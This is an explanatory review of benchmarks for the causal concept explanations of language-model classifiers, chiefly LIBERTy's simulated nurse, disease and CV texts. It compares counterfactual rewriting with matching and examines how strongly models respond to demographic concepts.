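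Labeling errors have a similar effect. Suppose food and service are unrelated, and half of the reviews praise each. If the labeler mistakes bad food for good in 20% of the bad-food reviews that praise the service, it will label the food as good in 60% of good-service reviews and 50% of the others. With enough reviews, the algorithm will connect the two concepts. Liu and colleagues tested whether labeling errors were related to the concepts and found no sign of this for GPT-4. For GPT-3.5, the test gave a p-value of 0.03, which suggests that its errors were not entirely independent of the concepts.

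Swapping the language models one role at a time would help show where an arrow comes from. In a later version of their study, Liu and colleagues had three models write the apple reviews, then had each model propose concepts for all the reviews. The quality of the concepts depended mostly on which model proposed them. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues gave every role to the model being explained, so when Gemini and Qwen produce different graphs, the cause may be how they classify, rewrite or label. Changing only the classifier, with the rewriter and labeler fixed, would show which arrows depend on the classifier. If an arrow changes when only the rewriter or labeler is swapped, it reflects the procedure.

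Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues use one model throughout because they want that model's own interpretation of the concepts. But how a model describes a text need not match how it classifies it. Mayne and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 a question about income in 50 wordings. Of the edits that had failed to change its decision as intended, 91.4% failed under every wording, so inconsistent decisions cannot explain most of the failures.

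Prior knowledge is easiest to detect when the truth is unusual. In one of Liu and colleagues' graphs, an apple's market potential influenced its rating, whereas language models tend to assume the reverse. DeepSeek-V3, reasoning from sample reviews, averaged 10% accuracy on the marks at the two ends of the link, which show its direction. With COAT, the average was 90%. For an explained model, the equivalent test would be to train a classifier to follow an odd rule, such as ignoring softness and preferring dull papayas. If the graph still had an arrow from softness to the prediction, the arrow would have to come from the procedure.

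Interventions inside the model don't need written labels. *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz, 2026) learns a graph over the sparse autoencoder features of GPT-2 Medium and intervenes on the features the graph singles out. These interventions scored 5.65 on the paper's measure of downstream effects, compared with 1.03 for a random baseline. This is direct evidence that the chosen features influence the model's computation. Confirming a particular arrow in the graph would require checking that changing the feature at its start affects the feature at its end, but not the reverse.

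## Testing explanations on texts from a known causal process

A causal graph learned from a language model's behavior is hard to check because nobody knows the true one. For LIBERTy, their 2026 benchmark, Toker and colleagues started by writing down a causal process, then had GPT-4o produce texts from it. To get a counterfactual text, they changed one concept and reran the process, so nobody had to guess how the text would have changed.

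### Three simulated processes

LIBERTy has three datasets, each built on a structural causal model with eight or nine variables:

| Dataset | Text | Label to predict | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interview of a nurse by human resources | No violence, verbal or physical | Gender, age, race, years in nursing, license, department, seniority |
| Disease detection | Post on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | Seven symptoms, each absent, mild or strong |
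| CV screening | Job applicant's personal statement | Not recommended, potential hire or recommended | Gender, race, age, education, socioeconomic status, work experience, volunteering, certificates |

The violence graph is a simplified version of one from a 2004 study of nurses in Minnesota, and US labor statistics inspired the CV graph. In both graphs, the other concepts cause the label. In the disease graph, the disease causes the symptoms, so changing a symptom doesn't change the disease.

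Most concepts have an equation that adds up the weighted values of their causes, adds random noise and rounds the result to one of the allowed levels. The equation for a nurse's department is:

department = round(0.5 × gender + 0.4 × race + 0.4 + noise)

Gender is 0 for women and 1 for men. The departments are family practice (0), intensive care (1), psychiatry (2) and emergency (3). The races are African American (0), Hispanic (1), white (2) and Asian (3), although this order has no meaning outside the simulation.

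GPT-4o then writes the text from the concept values, without seeing the graph. Toker and colleagues turned off its random sampling, because they could not have kept that randomness the same between a text and its counterfactual. But without sampling, GPT-4o wrote much the same story every time. They therefore gave it two more inputs, which they treat as noise variables and keep the same for a text and its counterfactual. One is a persona, which consists of a few facts about the author's life. The other is a template that guides the structure, such as an outline abstracted from one of 1,310 Reddit posts.

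### One nurse in two versions

One of the paper's examples is an interview with James, a 43-year-old African American man who works in psychiatry. He has ten years of experience, a practical nursing license and a position as experienced staff. The counterfactual changes his gender, following Pearl's three steps:

1. Abduction: retrieve the noise. The program stored it when it created James, so there is nothing to infer. Suppose the noise for his department was 0.8. The sum was then 0.5 + 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.7, which rounds to 2, psychiatry.
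2. Action: set gender to 0.
3. Prediction: recompute every concept downstream of gender. The sum for the department is now 1.2, which rounds to 1, so the nurse works in intensive care. License and seniority also depend on gender, but here they stay at the same level. GPT-4o writes a new interview from the updated values.

The simulated risk of violence changes too. Its equation is:

violence = round(0.5 × (gender + department) − 0.2 × (age + race + license + years + seniority) + 0.8 + noise)

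With noise of 0.3, the sum is 2.0 for James, which corresponds to physical violence, and 1.0 for the female nurse, which corresponds to verbal violence. Half of the drop comes from gender itself and half from the new department, so LIBERTy's reference effects are total effects.

An editor who had only James's interview could not have known about the move to intensive care. If the noise had been 1.2 instead of 0.8, James would still have worked in psychiatry, and so would his female counterpart.

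### Models, methods and scores

Toker and colleagues explained five models. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, T5 and a small Qwen 2.5 model on 1,500 texts per dataset, and prompted Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o without training them. The fine-tuned models predicted 49–74% of the labels correctly.

The explanation methods had another 500 texts per dataset to learn from, none of them counterfactuals. In the rewriting approach, Gemini 1.5 Pro edited each text with instructions to hold the confounders constant and let the mediators change. Five matching methods, each with its own similarity measure, averaged over the three most similar texts that had the new concept value. LEACE, which erases a concept from a representation, was tested only on the disease data, where a symptom can be absent.

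The error is the mean of the three distances used for CEBaB. The second score, order-faithfulness, compares two concept changes for the same text. Suppose these are the effects on the probabilities of no, verbal and physical violence:

| | Change of gender | Change of age | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | (0.2, 0.3, −0.5) | (0.3, 0.1, −0.4) | (−0.1, +0.2, −0.1) |
| Method | (0.1, 0.2, −0.3) | (0.3, 0.1, −0.4) | (−0.2, +0.1, +0.1) |

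The differences have the same sign for two of the three classes, so the method scores 0.67. By this definition, a method that reports no difference scores 0 whenever the reference effects differ, which is worse than guessing.

### Matching beats rewriting

The first two columns of results are averages over all three datasets and five models, except for LEACE, whose results cover three models on the disease data.

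| Method | Error | Order-faithfulness | Error: violence | Error: disease | Error: CVs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, encoder fine-tuned on the label | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Matching, predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Matching, predicted concept labels | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Matching, general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
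| Matching, pretrained DeBERTa | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Rewriting | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| LEACE | — | — | — | 0.65 | — |

LEACE's order-faithfulness on the disease data was 0.46. Rewriting had much lower errors on CEBaB than any kind of matching with real reviews, but matching did better than rewriting on LIBERTy.

The extent of this reversal varies by dataset and model. On the violence and CV data, rewriting had about the same error as matching with the two encoders that had no task-specific training. Its error was clearly higher than theirs only on the disease data. For GPT-4o's decisions about CVs, rewriting had the lowest error, 0.43, compared with 0.50 for fine-tuned matching.

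The winning method also had an unusual advantage, because its encoder and one of the explained models are both DeBERTa models fine-tuned to predict the label. Compared with matching on concept probabilities, the method lowered the error by 0.18 for DeBERTa, 0.08 for Qwen and 0.04 for GPT-4o. Its success is surprising because, on CEBaB, an encoder trained on star ratings did about as badly as random matching. Repeating the test with a different kind of encoder would show how much of the lead depends on the shared architecture.

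LEACE's result may understate what the method can do. According to the appendix, Toker and colleagues calculated the erasure from the model's final layer but applied it to the embedding layer, where the text enters the network. LEACE's guarantee covers only the representations used to calculate the erasure. If the appendix is accurate, the edit may have left much of the information about the symptom in place and removed other information.

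For global explanations, they combined the average effects of each concept's changes into one importance score and counted how many pairs of concepts each method ranked correctly. Fine-tuned matching ranked 85% of pairs correctly, the other matching methods 69–82%, LEACE 62%, rewriting 61% and ConceptSHAP 41%. Rewriting again varied widely. It ranked 20 of 21 pairs correctly for GPT-4o on the violence data, as many as fine-tuned matching, but only 7 of 21 for Qwen on the disease data.

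An explanation method can rank concepts well overall and still mislead someone looking for bias. The three concepts that most influenced Qwen in the violence data were gender, department and age. In place of department, rewriting put race in the top three, and fine-tuned matching put seniority.

### Why rewriting lost

Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to CEBaB's human-edited references, which they think favor rewriters that imitate human editing. They argue that such edits fail on LIBERTy because they follow the language model's assumptions instead of the mechanism that produced the texts. Matches do better because they come from that mechanism.

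A failure to follow changes downstream is probably not the main problem with rewriting. Rewriting had its largest error on the disease data, where this should matter least. Five of the seven symptoms there have no effect on any other concept, so an edit that changes only the symptom would be correct. Matching on concept labels also ignores downstream changes, yet it had a lower error than rewriting. For James, it would look for a woman who still works in psychiatry.

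The comparison of four rewriting prompts on the CV data gives their explanation some support. The paper describes the most accurate prompt as holding every other concept fixed, but the version printed in the appendix lists all the concepts with a note that some "may require adjustments to maintain logical consistency". The least accurate prompt forbids any other change. Going by the printed wording, giving Gemini more freedom helped slightly, so the result is not evidence for holding everything else fixed.

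A second possibility is that the reference texts differ from the originals in more than the concept. GPT-4o writes each counterfactual from scratch, and the examples in the appendix show how much can change:

- James says he trained as a registered nurse before choosing a practical license. The female nurse says she trained for the practical license from the start, although the license is the same in both versions.
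- A patient loses the symptom of slight weakness. The new post no longer mentions fatigue, but it adds that the patient struggles to keep up with the energy of a young niece and nephew.
- A job applicant's socioeconomic status changes from low to medium. The new statement adds that she has led teams and increased client engagement.

A hiring classifier may well reward the leadership experience, and LIBERTy would count that as an effect of socioeconomic status. This is correct under the benchmark's definitions, because GPT-4o is part of the causal process. But it is not what someone would want to know if they asked how the classifier treats applicants from poorer families.

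Toker and colleagues accept the loss of natural variety to get an exact counterfactual. The alternatives they mention are averaging over several counterfactuals and holding the sampling noise fixed, as Ravfogel and colleagues do.

Random changes in wording can't explain the whole result, because no method could predict them. For DeBERTa on the violence data, matching on concept probabilities had an error of 0.27, compared with 0.39 for rewriting. Neither method could have come that close if the references had been mostly such noise. Matching could, however, pick up a habit of GPT-4o's. If GPT-4o tends to add leadership experience when an applicant's status is medium, the matches will contain that detail too, while Gemini's edits may not.

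A third explanation is that matching benefits from a pool written by the same model as the references. Toker and colleagues regard this shared origin as a legitimate advantage, and an organization with a large archive of similar texts would have it too. However, CEBaB's pool also shared its source with the reviews being explained, and matching lost there. The difference may be that many diners wrote CEBaB's reviews, each in their own style, whereas GPT-4o wrote all of LIBERTy's texts and usually stated the concepts outright. In the interviews, for example, human resources asks nurses for their age and gender. Classifiers trained on 500 texts could identify the concepts with 90–96% accuracy, so a match on those concepts leaves less room for other differences than it would among real reviews.

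The scoring rule may have hurt rewriting as well. Rewriting's order-faithfulness for Llama on the disease data was 0.10. Unless nine in ten comparisons came out backwards, many must have shown no difference, probably because a small edit left Llama's output unchanged. On the violence data, rewriting scored 0.32 for Llama, while the matching methods scored 0.50–0.56, about what guessing would give. The gap remains large without Llama, with averages over the three datasets of 0.54 for rewriting and 0.78 for fine-tuned matching.

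Two changes to the experiment would distinguish between these explanations. If GPT-4o edited the texts instead of Gemini, the rewritten texts would share the references' style. If another model wrote the matching pool from the same causal graph, matching would lose its stylistic advantage, but the pool would still have the right relationships between concepts.

### Rewriting and LIBERTy's data with newer models

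Gemini 1.5 Pro is a 2024 model, so a newer rewriter might do better. In *CoBe*, Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues tested three 2026 models on a similar skill by asking them to rewrite each of 2,377 short scenarios as if one event had been different. GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced a causally valid version only 54% of the time on average.

In one scenario, a professor believes that listening to classical music on the drive to the observatory keeps the sky clear. One night he drives in silence, and clouds hide a comet. When asked what would have happened if he had played music, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered that the sky would have been clear. The most common mistake overall was changing events that the intervention could not affect. Raghavan and colleagues chose scenarios with obvious causal relations, whereas the relations in LIBERTy depend on weights and noise that no model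 could work out from a single text. Better reasoning would therefore help more with Raghavan and colleagues' scenarios than with LIBERTy's. For LIBERTy, a rewriter would also need data from the causal process to know how often changing a nurse's gender changes the nurse's department.

Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues learned causal graphs from patient descriptions in LIBERTy's disease data. The arrows between the symptoms differed from model to model. The study did not repeat the comparison between rewriting and matching.

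### Human edits or simulated references

CEBaB starts from reviews that people wrote after real meals, but its counterfactuals are guesses by editors who were not there. LIBERTy's counterfactuals follow exactly from its causal process, but the researchers invented that process. *CasualSynth* (2026), which concerns synthetic data more generally, likewise notes that a simulated counterfactual is correct under the working model, which may differ from the unknown true one.

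Toker and colleagues call their references "silver" instead of "gold" because the texts are synthetic. They argue that the process need not match reality, since the aim is to explain the classifier. A classifier's response to a text is real even if the nurse described in it is not. This is a good defense of the reference effects, but it doesn't guarantee that the same explanation method would perform best elsewhere. The ranking could depend on how explicit the concepts are in the texts, how much the writing style varies and how many similar texts are available.

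Thirteen annotators judged the quality of a sample of the texts. They gave the counterfactuals an average of 4.44 out of 5 for how plausibly the same person could have written them in a parallel world. They could find or infer 94% of the concept values overall, but only 85% in the CV data. If a statement leaves out an applicant's certificates, changing that concept may not change anything in the text that a classifier could respond to.

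CEBaB's edits capture direct effects, while LIBERTy's references are total effects, so a method that does well on only one benchmark may still be the right choice for that kind of effect.

### Sensitivity to gender, age and race

Toker and colleagues also use LIBERTy's counterfactuals to measure how strongly each model responds to each concept. For every text, they add up the absolute changes in the class probabilities, then average over texts and concept changes. The simulated-effect column gives the corresponding figure for the true label.

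| Concept | Simulated effect | DeBERTa | Qwen 2.5 | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence: gender | 1.271 | 1.192 | 1.314 | 0.227 | 0.594 |
| Violence: age | 1.154 | 0.758 | 1.045 | 0.226 | 0.300 |
| Violence: race | 0.484 | 0.350 | 0.691 | 0.224 | 0.724 |
| Violence: department | 1.232 | 0.595 | 1.308 | 0.227 | 1.203 |
| Violence: license | 0.572 | 0.595 | 0.656 | 0.211 | 0.279 |
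| CVs: gender | 0.369 | 0.432 | 0.361 | 0.283 | 0.208 |
| CVs: age | 0.913 | 0.613 | 0.503 | 0.397 | 0.355 |
| CVs: race | 0.636 | 0.715 | 0.522 | 0.374 | 0.417 |
| CVs: certificates | 0.599 | 0.732 | 0.425 | 0.329 | 0.227 |

In the abstract of the version published in July 2026, Toker and colleagues report that "proprietary LLMs show markedly reduced sensitivity to demographic concepts" and suggest that training meant to reduce bias is probably the cause. However, GPT-4o is the only proprietary model in the study, and Llama, an open-weight model, was even less sensitive to all three demographic concepts in the violence data.

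Llama's scores in that dataset are between 0.208 and 0.227 for all seven concepts. A nurse's race, license and department seem unlikely to matter equally. Llama's output may instead have changed because of incidental differences between any two versions of a text. One could check this by having GPT-4o write a second interview from the same facts in a different order and measuring how much Llama's output changes.

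GPT-4o responded weakly to age in both datasets and to gender in the CV data, even though the prompts linked gender, age and race to workplace violence and instructed it to use demographic information when judging applicants. But it also responded weakly to license and certificates, which are not demographic. A general tendency to rely on a few concepts, such as department, would explain both findings without any special treatment of demographics. GPT-4o also had no training on the simulated labels, so there is no reason to expect it to reproduce the simulated effects.

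Race in the violence data is the clearest exception to the main result, because GPT-4o's response was larger than the simulated effect. This isn't necessarily a sign of racial bias, since race also influences a nurse's department, license and seniority. Ignoring rounding, each step up the race scale raises the department value by 0.4, which adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the simulated risk of violence. The direct effect of race subtracts 0.2, which cancels this increase, and the other paths add little. A model whose predictions depended on department but not directly on race would lack this offset, so it would appear more sensitive to race than the simulated outcome is.

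GPT-4o's strong response to department, at 1.203, makes this explanation plausible. The same path may account for part of its gender score of 0.594. Measuring GPT-4o's direct response to race or gender would require changing that concept while holding department and the other mediators fixed. LIBERTy's causal model allows this, but its total effects do not measure the direct response.
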